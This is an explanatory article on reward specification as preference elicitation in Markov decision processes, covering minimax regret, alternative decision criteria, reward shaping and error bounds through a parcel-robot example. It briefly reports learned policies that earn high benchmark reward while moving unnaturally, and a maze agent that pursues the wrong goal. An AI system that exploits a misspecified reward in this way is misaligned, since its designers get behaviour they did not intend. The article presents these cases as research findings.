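# Reward specification as preference elicitation: how precise a reward function must be for a good policy

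## Why reward functions are hard to write, and what eliciting them changes

A reward function assigns a number to each action an automated system can take in each situation. A designer supplies these numbers, and a computer searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. This is how both planning software and reinforcement learning work, the latter being the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through repeated attempts. If the numbers misdescribe what the designer wants, a better search can collect more reward without producing the behaviour the designer wants.

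Most designers find the numbers by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had arrived at their latest reward function that way. Large language models now do part of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study from the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, describes the usual loop, in which a model writes a reward function as code, a learning algorithm trains on it, a person or program scores the result, and the model revises the code. Rewards from this loop typically score far above human-written ones, but the scores can be misleading. Of 67 learned policies for a simulated humanoid meant to walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The only two raters were co-authors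 of the study, but the films show robots flailing, and most viewers would probably agree with them.

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), Regan and Boutilier of the University of Toronto treated writing a reward function as preference elicitation, the task of finding out what a person wants by asking questions. Their program stops the questions once it has enough information to choose a good course of action, and leaves the rest of the reward function unspecified. Explaining why these gaps can be harmless requires the model in which the rewards appear.

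### Decisions in sequence

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of repeated decisions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. For a delivery robot, a state might record where the robot is and whether it carries a parcel, and the actions might be to drive quickly, drive slowly or set the parcel down. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

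A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Since a policy can run indefinitely, its rewards could add up to infinity. To prevent this, the model multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead counts for about 0.60. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it collects on average.

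One can compute that value by following the robot through time and adding up rewards as they come. There is another way to do the sum, and it matters more here. Take one state and one action. For each time step, work out the probability that the policy has the robot in that state taking that action, multiply by the discount for that step, and add the results over all steps:

f(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t · Pr(the robot is in s and takes a at step t)

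This is the visit frequency of the pair (s, a). Suppose γ is 0.9 and a policy takes the robot through a certain doorway at the start, and again two steps later with probability one half. The visit frequency of the doorway is then 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 1.405. If each passage carries a reward of −2, the doorway contributes −2.81 to the value of the policy. Summing such contributions over all states and actions gives the whole value:

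value = Σ f(s, a) · r(s, a) = f · r

The dot means multiplying matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. The total is the same as before, but summed by state and action instead of by time. This form separates r, which holds what the person cares about, from f, which depends on the policy and how the world works. A computer that knows the transition probabilities can calculate f for any policy before anyone specifies rewards.

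The value is also linear in the rewards. Raising one reward by 0.1 raises a policy's value by 0.1 times the corresponding visit frequency, whatever the other rewards are. If a policy never reaches a state, the rewards there have no effect on its value. For two policies with visit frequencies f and g, the difference in value is (f − g) · r, so a reward affects the choice between them only where their visit frequencies differ. For example, if two policies cross a doorway equally often (after discounting), we can compare them without knowing the reward for crossing it.

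Visit frequencies satisfy a linear equation for each state, in which the discounted visits to the state equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the expected flow into it from all states. Any non-negative numbers f(s, a) that satisfy these equations are the visit frequencies of some policy. That policy takes action a in state s with probability f(s, a) divided by the sum of f over all actions in s. When the reward function is known, finding the best policy therefore means maximising f · r under linear constraints, a problem that standard software solves well.

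### A robot that delivers parcels

The argument from here on uses a small invented example. A robot delivers parcels in a building and sometimes scratches the floor when it hurries. The reward is 1 for a delivery and −c for a scratch, where c is unknown but between 0 and 4. The robot can choose among three policies, and the table gives their expected discounted totals.

| Policy | Deliveries | Scratches | Value |
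|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 10 − 4c |
| Medium | 8 | 1 | 8 − c |
| Slow | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The totals are visit frequencies summed over all the states in which a delivery or a scratch can happen. Later deliveries and scratches count for less, so the totals are lower than the raw counts. A Fast robot, for example, makes more than ten deliveries in its working life. The value column is f · r, where f and r each have two entries, one for deliveries and one for scratches.

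The robot can also pick one of the three policies at random at the start and stick to it. Choosing Fast or Medium with equal probability gives an average of 9 deliveries and 2.5 scratches, so its value is 9 − 2.5c. The value of any such mixture is the average of the policies' values, weighted by the probability of picking each one, again because value is linear.

The reward dimension is the number of independent unknown numbers in the reward function, and in this example it is one. Yet the building's manager may still be unable to supply that number, since it is unclear what it would mean to be sure that a scratch offsets the value of 1.7 deliveries rather than 1.4.

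### Where the difficulty comes from

The first difficulty Regan and Boutilier list is translating preferences into exact numbers. Decision analysts, who help people think through hard choices, had faced this problem long before, and their classic method is the standard gamble. An interviewer asks a patient with an illness whether they would take a pill that cures it with probability p and otherwise kills them painlessly. The interviewer varies p until the answer changes. That value of p is the utility of living with the illness, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

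The method is theoretically sound but unreliable in practice. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) reviews evidence from medicine that different elicitation techniques give very different results for the same person. People need training before they can answer, and a significant share still contradict themselves. Even the order in which the interviewer tries values of p affects the final figure. Answers are most reliable far from the point of indifference and least reliable close to it, where the interviewer has to ask to get an exact number. Stated prices have a related weakness. Boutilier (2014), in *2534 Lecture 3*, recounts an experiment in which business executives wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers before bidding for wine and chocolate. Those with digits above 50 bid 60 to 120% more.

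A reward function is also hard to write because it needs a number for every action in every state. Even a toy problem that Regan and Boutilier used to test their method, sharing three units of computing resource between two servers, has 90 states and 10 actions, and so 900 entries. Assuming some structure reduces the number of unknowns. Abbeel and Ng assume that an expert's unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features in their work on *apprenticeship learning*, in which a system learns from the expert's behaviour. The parcel robot's reward has the same form, with deliveries and scratches as the features, so it has only one unknown even though the building has many states. In the medical problem that Chajewska and colleagues studied, a woman's choices about prenatal testing, five attributes combine into 108 possible outcomes, and an additive structure of this kind reduces the number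 of parameters to 27. Eliciting these still takes a long interview if each one requires a series of gambles.

The remaining difficulty arises only in sequences of decisions. A state can be good in itself, or good because of what it leads to. The reward r(s, a) should record only what is good in itself, since the planner works out the value of what follows. People confuse the two. A manager deciding how much reward the robot should get for reaching the lift may choose a large number, because a robot at the lift is about to deliver something. The planner then counts the delivery twice, once when the robot reaches the lift and once when it makes the delivery.

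Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with expertise in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The simulated agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step, and its task is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. The participants had to choose only four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Of these participants, 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy did not match the task. One participant ranked the four conditions sensibly: 1 for neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only, and −1 for both. Under those rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. The agent gets 0.3 for each step it spends there hungry but not thirsty, while walking to the food risks making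 it thirsty as well, which gives −1.

83% of the participants described their method as some form of ranking how good each condition is, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. They had only four numbers to choose, so the errors can hardly come from having too many. Ranking may not explain all the errors, since 97% of participants also rewarded intermediate steps, a common trick to speed up learning that the task did not need. The study also used only one grid world, and most participants were students. Still, if experts misjudge four numbers in a world they can see at a glance, it is hard to trust a layperson's numbers in a larger one. Regan and Boutilier say their 2009 method does not address the confusion of reward with long-term value, and they still ask about immediate rewards.

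### Why the reward is the part to ask about

An MDP's transition probabilities can be as numerous as its rewards, but Regan and Boutilier argue that the two should be treated differently. The workings of a domain are often stable, and a program can learn them from recorded data or its own experience. Rewards reflect a particular user's goals, and no observation of the world would reveal them except in special settings with a simple, measurable goal. Regan and Boutilier call the observability of reward a "convenient fiction" of the reinforcement-learning literature. For example, a robot maker can measure once how often a given wheel speed leads to a scratch on a given floor, but how much a scratch matters differs between a warehouse and a museum.

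The argument was first made in medicine. In *Utility elicitation as a classification problem*, Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (1998) observed that the probabilities in a decision model stay the same from user to user while the utilities change. Clinics had nevertheless often applied one "universal" utility function to all patients. According to the 2000 paper by Chajewska and colleagues, this led to prenatal testing being recommended to all women over 35, although the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about the risk of miscarriage and about raising a child with Down's syndrome.

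The person who writes a reward function is often not the person whose preferences it should reflect. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) studied this situation with 11 practitioners, who had to choose between reward functions on behalf of another stakeholder, such as a domain expert. Trial and error helps little here, because practitioners cannot tell from their own reactions whether the behaviour is right.

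### From single choices to policies

Classical decision analysis elicits the whole utility function before looking for the best decision. It assigns 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst, then uses standard gambles to place every other outcome between them. Chajewska, Koller and Parr merged the two stages. Their program starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from earlier patients. It finds the decision with the highest expected utility under that distribution and estimates the patient's expected loss from accepting it now. If that loss is below a set threshold, the program stops. Otherwise it asks the question expected to bring the greatest improvement, updates the distribution, and repeats.

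They tested the program on 51 utility functions that an earlier study had collected from pregnant women. Depending on the mother's age, it needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions with the looser of two thresholds and 5.9 to 9.0 with the stricter one, which is few for a model with 108 outcomes. The questions also tended to fall well away from the patient's point of indifference, which makes the answers more reliable. But the stopping rule controls only the average loss, so a patient with unusual preferences can lose much more. At the looser threshold, the average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the largest loss for any woman was 0.28.

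*Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier) and the later *Constraint-based optimization and utility elicitation using the minimax decision criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) describe a version that needs no distribution. It keeps only a record of which utility functions remain possible and evaluates a decision by the most the user could lose by choosing it, a criterion known as minimax regret. The 2006 paper also explains why collecting full information is usually wasted effort. There is no need to learn how much a customer would like a car that the factory cannot build, or to put a precise figure on an option that is certain to be worse than another. The questions needed to get from a nearly optimal decision to the optimal one may also burden the user more than the improvement is worth.

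These methods dealt with one-off choices, but they carry over to sequential ones because value is linear in the unknown rewards, just as expected utility is linear in the unknown utilities. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, writes the expected utility of a one-off decision under uncertainty as p · u, the probabilities of the outcomes times their utilities. In an MDP, the value of a policy is f · r, with visit frequencies in place of probabilities and rewards in place of utilities. The sequential problem is harder in practice because the number of policies is enormous. Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, credits Xu and Mannor, also in 2009, with proposing the same criterion for MDPs with imprecise rewards.

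In the task that Regan and Boutilier set, everything in the MDP is known except the reward function, about which a person can answer questions. The goal is to find the least precise specification of the reward that still allows the program to compute an optimal or near-optimal policy. The program can therefore succeed with only a vague idea of most rewards, and if it has learned every reward to two decimal places, it has probably asked more questions than it needed to.

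### The set of rewards that remain possible

To work with a partial specification, a program needs a precise record of what it does and does not know. Regan and Boutilier use the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function consistent with what the person has said so far. They describe it by linear inequalities,

Ar ≤ b

where r is the list of unknown rewards. Each row of the table A, together with the matching entry of the list b, states one constraint. An MDP with such a set in place of a single reward function is an imprecise-reward MDP.

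A user or an expert in the field may know limits on a reward before the first question is asked. For the robot, c is at least 0 and at most 4, which gives the constraints −c ≤ 0 and c ≤ 4 in the required form.

The manager's answers add further rows. If the manager says that the reward for a scratch is at least −3, then c ≤ 3. If the manager would rather accept one scratch than leave a parcel undelivered, then 1 − c ≥ 0, so c ≤ 1. The second answer gives as exact a constraint as the first, although its question contains no number. If the manager compares two longer stretches of behaviour, we count the discounted deliveries and scratches in each, multiply them by their rewards, and require the preferred stretch's total to be at least as large as the other's.

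Observed behaviour can supply constraints too. Suppose a skilled operator has been steering the robot by hand, with visit frequencies f, and the operator's policy is optimal for the true reward. Then no other policy, with visit frequencies g, can have a higher value, so (g − f) · r ≤ 0 for every g, and each inequality adds a row to A. Inferring rewards from behaviour this way is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition that, in each state, the expert's action must lead to a future at least as valuable as any alternative action would.

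Many reward functions are consistent with the same behaviour. A reward function that is zero everywhere satisfies all of these inequalities, because it makes all policies equally good, and doubling all the rewards leaves the inequalities unchanged. Behaviour therefore can't set the scale, which in the robot's case comes from the decision to count a delivery as 1. The inference also assumes that the operator acts optimally, and an operator who is tired or in a hurry will produce false constraints.

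Linear constraints, whatever their source, make the set convex, which means that any weighted average of two possible reward functions is also possible. New constraints can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Regan and Boutilier also assume that the set is bounded, which is true whenever each reward has an upper and a lower limit. If these limits are the only constraints, the set is a box with one dimension for each unknown reward. For the parcel robot, the box is the interval from 0 to 4, with no probabilities attached to the values inside it.

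## Deciding how good a policy has to be

When the program has only the information that c, the penalty for a scratch measured in deliveries, lies between 0 and 4, it cannot determine which of the robot's policies is best. Fast is best if c is less than 2/3, Medium if c is between 2/3 and 2, and Slow if c is more than 2. According to Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, decision theorists agree that nobody should pick an option if another is at least as good in every possible case and better in some. That principle rules out none of the three policies, so the program needs a criterion that turns a policy's many possible values into a single score.

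### Regret and its worst case

Regan and Boutilier score a policy by its regret, the value lost by following it instead of the best policy for the true reward. Write F for the visit frequencies that policies can achieve and R for the feasible reward set. For a policy with visit frequencies f,

regret(f, r) = max over g in F of (g · r) − f · r

If a scratch costs 3, for example, Slow is the best policy and is worth 6. Medium is worth 5, so its regret is 1. Since the true reward is unknown, the program looks for the largest regret that the feasible set allows, and then for the policy that makes this figure smallest:

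max regret(f) = max over r in R of regret(f, r)

minimax regret = min over f in F of max regret(f)

Regan and Boutilier describe the calculation as a game in which the program chooses a policy and an adversary then chooses the reward that maximizes the loss. The adversary is only a device for finding the worst case and does not imply that the manager is hostile. The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the criterion in 1951, though he did not endorse it. Researchers still use it. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026), for example, applies it to a finite list of MDPs that may differ in their transitions and starting states as well as their rewards.

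It is often easier to compare two policies at a time. The pairwise max regret of f against g is the most that anyone could lose by choosing f instead of g:

pairwise max regret(f, g) = max over r in R of (g − f) · r

A policy's max regret is the largest of its pairwise figures. For the robot they are as follows.

| Chosen policy | Against Fast | Against Medium | Against Slow | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
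| Fast | 0 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Slow | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Medium has the smallest maximum regret. It earns 2 less than Fast if the scratch penalty c is 0 and 2 less than Slow if c is 4. Randomly mixing the three policies can't reduce this maximum. If the robot uses Fast with probability p, Slow with probability s and Medium otherwise, its regret is 2 − 2p + 2s at c = 0 and 2 + 10p − 2s at c = 4. The first is below 2 only if p > s and the second only if s > 5p, which can't both be true.

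These calculations need only the two ends of the interval because regret is convex in c. Each policy's value is a straight line in c, and the best achievable value at each c is the height of the highest line. The curve this traces can bend upwards but never downwards, and subtracting the chosen policy's line doesn't change that, so regret is always highest at one end of an interval. Medium's regret, for example, falls from 2 to 0 as c rises to 2/3, stays at 0 until c reaches 2, and rises back to 2 at c = 4.

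With several unknown rewards, the corners of the feasible set replace the two ends. A box with n unknowns has 2^n corners, so larger problems need a more efficient method than checking each one.

If a policy has a max regret of δ, no other policy is worth more than δ above it, whichever reward in the feasible set is the true one. A manager who installs Medium and later works out exactly how much scratches matter will find that no other policy would have beaten it by more than two deliveries. If δ is 0, the policy is optimal even though nobody knows the reward. This guarantee applies to average discounted totals, not to each individual run. It is also only relative to other policies. If c is 4, Medium is worth only 4, and the manager knows only that no other policy would have been worth more than 6.

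### Other ways to score a policy

Most earlier work on MDPs with uncertain parameters used maximin, which picks the policy with the best worst-case value:

maximin value = max over f in F of min over r in R of f · r

Each policy reaches its minimum value at c = 4, where Fast is worth −6, Medium 4 and Slow 6, so maximin picks Slow. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that maximin sometimes calls for a random choice. In its example, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, but nobody knows which. Choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an average reward of 1/2 per step, while always taking the same action guarantees only 0.

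Manski points out that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret. Maximin judges a policy by its lowest possible value, while minimax regret judges it by how far its value can fall below what was achievable. If scratches turn out to be harmless, choosing Slow loses four deliveries with no benefit, but this loss doesn't affect the maximin choice because Slow's lowest value is still 6. Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic", as Manski recounts in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019). The two rules agree when the best achievable value is the same for every feasible reward, since regret is then a constant minus the value. A manager might still prefer maximin if a contract required the robot's total never to fall below 5, because Medium could break that contract and Slow could not.

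The other common approach is to put a probability distribution, or prior, on the unknown rewards and pick the policy with the highest expected value. Because value is linear in the rewards, the expected value of a policy is f · E[r], so only the average reward matters. If every value of c from 0 to 4 is equally likely, the average is 2, so Fast is worth 2 and the other two policies are tied at 6. A manager who was certain that c is 2 would get the same scores.

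*Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* (Delage and Mannor, 2007) proposed a compromise between optimistic and pessimistic views. Its percentile criterion also needs a prior, and a confidence level such as 90%. A policy's score is the highest value it reaches or exceeds with that probability. Under the uniform prior, c is at most 3.6 with probability 90%, which gives Fast −4.4, Medium 4.4 and Slow 6. At a level of 50%, Medium and Slow tie again, and below 50% Slow no longer wins. Regan and Boutilier object that the criterion is neither fully Bayesian nor able to bound the loss. For example, the 90% scores would be the same if the top tenth of the prior stretched from 3.6 to 100 instead of stopping at 4.

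| Policy | Worst value | 90% value | Expected value | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | −6 | −4.4 | 2 | 12 |
| Medium | 4 | 4.4 | 6 | 2 |
| Slow | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

A low max regret also limits how far a policy can fall short on the other three criteria. If a policy has a max regret of δ, no other policy beats it by more than δ under any feasible reward, so it falls at most δ short of the best worst-case value, the best expected value and the best value at any percentile. Medium, for example, falls short of Slow by 2 on worst value and by 1.6 at 90%. Doing well on the other criteria doesn't guarantee a low max regret. Slow is best or tied for best in the other three columns, but its max regret is twice Medium's. As the manager's answers reduce δ, the choice of criterion matters less, and at δ = 0 the policy is optimal by all four.

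### Options that nobody picks

The main objection to minimax regret is that its recommendation can depend on options that are not chosen. Suppose a software update disables the robot's Slow setting. The manager was going to use Medium anyway, so the update should not change the recommendation, but it does. With Slow gone, Medium is the best policy at c = 4, and it has regret only if scratches hardly matter, in which case Fast is better. Using Fast with probability p lowers the regret at c = 0 to 2 − 2p and raises the regret at c = 4 to 10p. These are equal at p = 1/6, so the new recommendation is 1/6 Fast and 5/6 Medium, with a minimax regret of 5/3. A manager with six robots in similar buildings could get the same average by running one on Fast and five on Medium.

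Chernoff made this criticism in 1954, and *Decisions Under Ignorance*, a problem set from the University of Washington, illustrates it with an everyday example. A diner chooses chocolate cake from a menu that also offers lemon cake and ice cream, then switches to lemon cake on learning that the ice cream has run out. This violates Chernoff's condition, which requires that an option chosen from a long menu still be a permitted choice from any shorter menu that contains it. Expected value and maximin satisfy the condition because they score each policy separately. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that adding or removing actions never changes how a maximin rule ranks the rest, while no fixed ranking can represent the choices of someone who minimises regret.

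One reply is that only options that would be best at some value of c can have this effect. Slow matters because it would be the best policy if c were above 2. A policy with 9 deliveries and 3 scratches, worth 9 − 3c, is not the best at any c, so adding or removing it doesn't change the regret of any other policy. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) derives a form of minimax regret from axioms that include independence of never strictly optimal alternatives, the weaker requirement that options like this one not affect the choice. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and treats violations of the stronger condition as a sign that a person faces ambiguity, meaning uncertainty they can't assign probabilities to. On this view the switch to a mixture is reasonable, because Medium was partly a way to limit regret if c was high, and removing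 Slow lowers that regret.

Manski replies that a policy that uniquely minimises max regret is never dominated, so violating Chernoff's condition is not a sound reason to dismiss the rule. This answers the worry that minimax regret might recommend a plainly bad policy, but it does not make the choices consistent. The inconsistency is at least limited in size, because removing an option never increases the max regret of the remaining policies. A manager who keeps using Medium after the update still has regret of at most 2, compared with 5/3 for the mixture. The objection is stronger when someone is building the model, because a designer who leaves out an action the robot could take may unintentionally change the recommendation.

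### A prior or a guarantee

The case for using a prior starts from axioms of rational choice. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) summarises the classic result that anyone whose choices satisfy a set of reasonable assumptions acts as if they had assigned probabilities to the possibilities and were maximising expected utility. A more practical argument is that minimax regret treats the ends of the interval the same as the middle, even if the manager thinks the ends are far-fetched. Suppose that interviews with managers of similar buildings suggest an average c of 0.5. Fast is then worth 8 on average and Medium 7.5, but minimax regret still picks Medium because it does not use the interviews.

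Boutilier and colleagues accept that Bayesian methods may suit some problems, but they doubt that the good priors these methods need are usually available. A prior over the utility functions of a wide class of users is hard to construct, and calculating with it requires approximations that make it less appealing in theory. Upper and lower bounds are easier to obtain and maintain. They also argue that a good average does little to console a user whose own decision turns out badly. They report that clients of automated procurement systems did not want to "leave money on the table", even when the odds of doing so were low, and wanted a guaranteed limit on what they could lose. In the robot's case, if the manager follows the interviews and installs Fast, and the true penalty for a scratch in this building is 4, the loss is 12. A Bayesian would answer that the average already gives such losses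 their proper weight, which is true if the prior is right.

Setting the bounds takes judgement too. If the manager had said that c could be as high as 6, the minimax-regret policy would be Medium with probability 2/3 and Slow with probability 1/3, and the minimax regret would rise to 8/3. Manski acknowledges that the set of possibilities is subjective, but says that theory and data should make it credible. The approaches can be used together. Max regret is an upper limit on the expected loss under any prior on the feasible set. For example, Medium's expected loss under the uniform prior is 2/3, while its max regret is 2. Medium and Slow have the same expected value under that prior, but Medium's lower max regret is a reason to prefer it.

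Expected value also gives little weight to situations that are rare in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study how this can lead to goal misgeneralisation, where a trained system remains capable in new situations but behaves as if it had a different goal from the intended one. In one of their environments, a simulated mouse learns to find cheese in mazes. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, so a mouse that heads for the corner scores almost full marks. With returns scaled between 0 and 1, the researchers prove that if mazes with the cheese elsewhere make up no more than a share ε of training, a policy within ε of the best expected value can still have learned the wrong goal. A policy within ε of the minimax regret, by contrast, falls at most ε short of the best possible return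 on any mix of the mazes considered.

In the experiments, ordinary training on the cheese-in-the-corner mazes failed unless at least about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere, while all the regret-based methods worked with 1%. In a more complex game with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best achievable score was wrong. The adversary chooses the maze, not the reward function. The theorem assumes that the reward function is correct, so it gives no guarantee when the reward is wrong.

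### Choosing a tolerance

The tolerance is the max regret at which the person or designer agrees to stop asking questions. Regan and Boutilier say only that it should be "an acceptable level". A ranking of the policies is not enough to apply the tolerance because, as Boutilier and colleagues note, a ranking does not show how far a policy falls short of the best one.

One safe rule for setting the tolerance is to stop asking questions when another would take more of the manager's time and effort than an improvement of δ is worth, because learning the reward exactly could improve the chosen policy by at most δ. A question that takes less may still not be worth asking, since a typical answer improves the policy by much less than δ. For the robot, a max regret of 2 is large compared with totals of 6 to 10, so a few more questions are probably worthwhile. At γ = 0.95, a discounted loss of 2 is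 equivalent to losing a tenth of a delivery at every step.

A max regret of 2 is meaningful here only because a delivery has a reward of 1. Grand-Clément notes that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Adding a constant β raises every policy's value by β/(1 − γ), so regret stays the same, but multiplying rewards multiplies regret by the same factor. If the reward for a delivery were 100 and the penalty for a scratch were 100c, the robot would behave as before, but Medium's max regret would be 200. A tolerance of 0.5, which is sensible on the original scale, would then be far too strict.

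The person therefore needs an anchor, a fixed unit for both the rewards and the tolerance. It could be a delivery, a sum of money, or a scale on which total returns lie between 0 and 1, as in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' proofs. Without an anchor, the feasible set might contain every positive multiple of each reward function, and the max regret of any policy would then be either zero or infinite.

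The choice of anchor can also change the recommendation. If a delivery is worth 1 and c lies between 0.5 and 4, the minimax-regret policy is Medium with probability 4/7 and Slow with probability 3/7. If the designer instead fixes the cost of a scratch at 1 and makes a delivery worth 1/c, the preferences are the same in different units, but the minimax-regret policy becomes Fast with probability 1/7 and Medium with probability 6/7. Dividing by c shrinks the losses where scratches matter a lot and enlarges them where scratches matter little, so caution becomes less attractive. Maximizing expected value has the same weakness. Under a uniform prior on c, the change of units moves the choice from Slow to Medium. The anchor should therefore be something whose worth the manager is sure of, whatever the answers to the remaining questions. If each delivery earns the building a known fee, a delivery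 is a good anchor, and the manager can state the tolerance as a number of fees.

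## How much error in the reward a policy can tolerate

The manager's estimate of c will almost certainly be wrong, and so will most entries of any larger reward function. The size of an error is a poor guide to how much it worsens the chosen policy. Some very large changes to a reward function leave the ranking of policies unchanged, while a small change in the wrong place can make a worse policy rank first.

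### Changes that cost nothing

The simplest harmless change is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number, as in the earlier example where a delivery was worth 100. A less obvious one is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. For this we let the reward depend on the next state s′ as well as on s and a. The designer picks any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and changes the reward to

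r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 0.95 and the designer gives the lift a potential of 0.5 and every other state a potential of 0. The robot gains an extra 0.475 when it reaches the lift and loses 0.5 when it leaves. If it leaves one step later, the loss discounted to the moment of arrival is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, which cancels the gain. The robot loses 0.025 for each step it waits at the lift, and if it waits forever, these discounted losses also add up to 0.475.

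*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that the same cancellation happens on every path. Each potential enters the discounted sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the potential of the starting state, which the policy does not control. Every policy's value therefore changes by the same amount, and regret stays the same. This does not hold if a manager rewards the robot for reaching the lift without penalizing it for leaving, because the robot can then collect the bonus repeatedly by driving in and out.

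For tasks that end, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the potential must also be zero in every final state. Otherwise, if the robot's shift ended at the lift, it would keep the 0.475 and have an incentive to go there.

Potential shaping is also the only addition to a reward that always preserves the optimal policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) restates the 1999 result in a strong form. For any other addition, the old and new optimal policies have nothing in common under some reward function and some transition probabilities. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that this holds only if the designer assumes nothing about the transitions or the reward. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can safely use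 other additions too.

That freedom exists because a policy's value depends only on the average reward for each action. A designer can therefore move reward from one possible next state to another as long as the average stays the same, a change known as redistribution. Suppose that driving quickly down a corridor scratches the floor one time in ten, and that c is 2. A penalty of 2 for each scratch then gives every policy the same value as a penalty of 0.2 for each fast trip. But if new wheels halve the risk of a scratch, the average penalty for a fast trip falls to 0.1 under the first rule and stays at 0.2 under the second. Rewards for transitions that cannot happen can take any value.

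*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proved that this list is complete. In a given environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution turns one into the other.

Skalse and Abate distinguish the strict requirement that two reward functions rank all policies alike from the weaker one that they have the same optimal policies. In the robot example, no two values of c rank all policies alike if we count random mixtures of Fast, Medium and Slow as policies, but every c between 2/3 and 2 makes Medium the best. Most of the precision in an exact value of c therefore affects only the ranking of policies that nobody will use.

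### A bound that treats all errors alike

Suppose a designer's estimate r̂ of the true reward r is off by at most ε in every entry. How much less true reward can the optimal policy for r̂ receive than the optimal policy for r?

At each time step the robot takes exactly one action in one state, so the visit frequencies of any policy add up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ). If each reward is off by at most ε, the value of any policy with visit frequencies f is therefore off by at most

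|f · r̂ − f · r| ≤ ε/(1 − γ)

Now let f be the policy that is optimal for the estimate and g the policy that is optimal for the true reward. Then

g · r ≤ g · r̂ + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ f · r̂ + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ f · r + 2ε/(1 − γ)

The outer steps apply the bound on the error in a policy's value, once to g and once to f. The middle step holds because f is at least as good as g under the estimate. So the regret of f is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) prove both parts of this argument as lemmas in *STARC*.

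At γ = 0.95 the bound is 40ε, so to guarantee a regret of no more than 2, the designer would have to specify every reward to within 0.05. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 200ε, and the same guarantee requires specifying every reward to within 0.01. Using the interview methods described earlier, few people could give even one reward that accurately, let alone the 900 in Regan and Boutilier's toy problem.

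Without further information, the bound cannot be improved. An example is a machine with one state and two buttons, where pressing one button gives a true reward of ε and pressing the other gives −ε. An estimate of 0 for both is within ε of the truth, but it gives the planner no basis for choosing between them. If it picks the wrong button, it loses 2ε at every step, for a discounted total of exactly 2ε/(1 − γ). The loss is this large only when the errors are as large as possible, have opposite signs, and affect actions that the optimal and chosen policies take at every step. In most problems, few errors meet all three conditions.

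### Errors matter where the policies differ

A sharper bound keeps track of where the errors are. With f and g as before, the regret of f is (g − f) · r, and we can split it into two parts:

regret = (g − f) · (r − r̂) + (g − f) · r̂

The last term is zero or negative, because f is optimal for the estimate. Dropping it, and ignoring any cancellation between errors of opposite sign, gives

regret ≤ Σ |g(s, a) − f(s, a)| · |r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)|

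Each error now counts in proportion to the difference between the two policies' visit frequencies at that point, so an error has no effect in a basement that neither policy enters or a doorway that both cross equally often. If all errors are at most ε, the bound is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), because each policy's visit frequencies add up to 1/(1 − γ).

*Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026) uses a similar split in a harder setting, where the losses change from round to round and the learner works from estimates of them. It divides regret into the error in the estimated loss of the learner's policy, the error in the estimated loss of the comparison policy, and the regret measured on the estimated losses. In the simpler case here, the program optimises the estimate exactly, so the third term cannot be positive.

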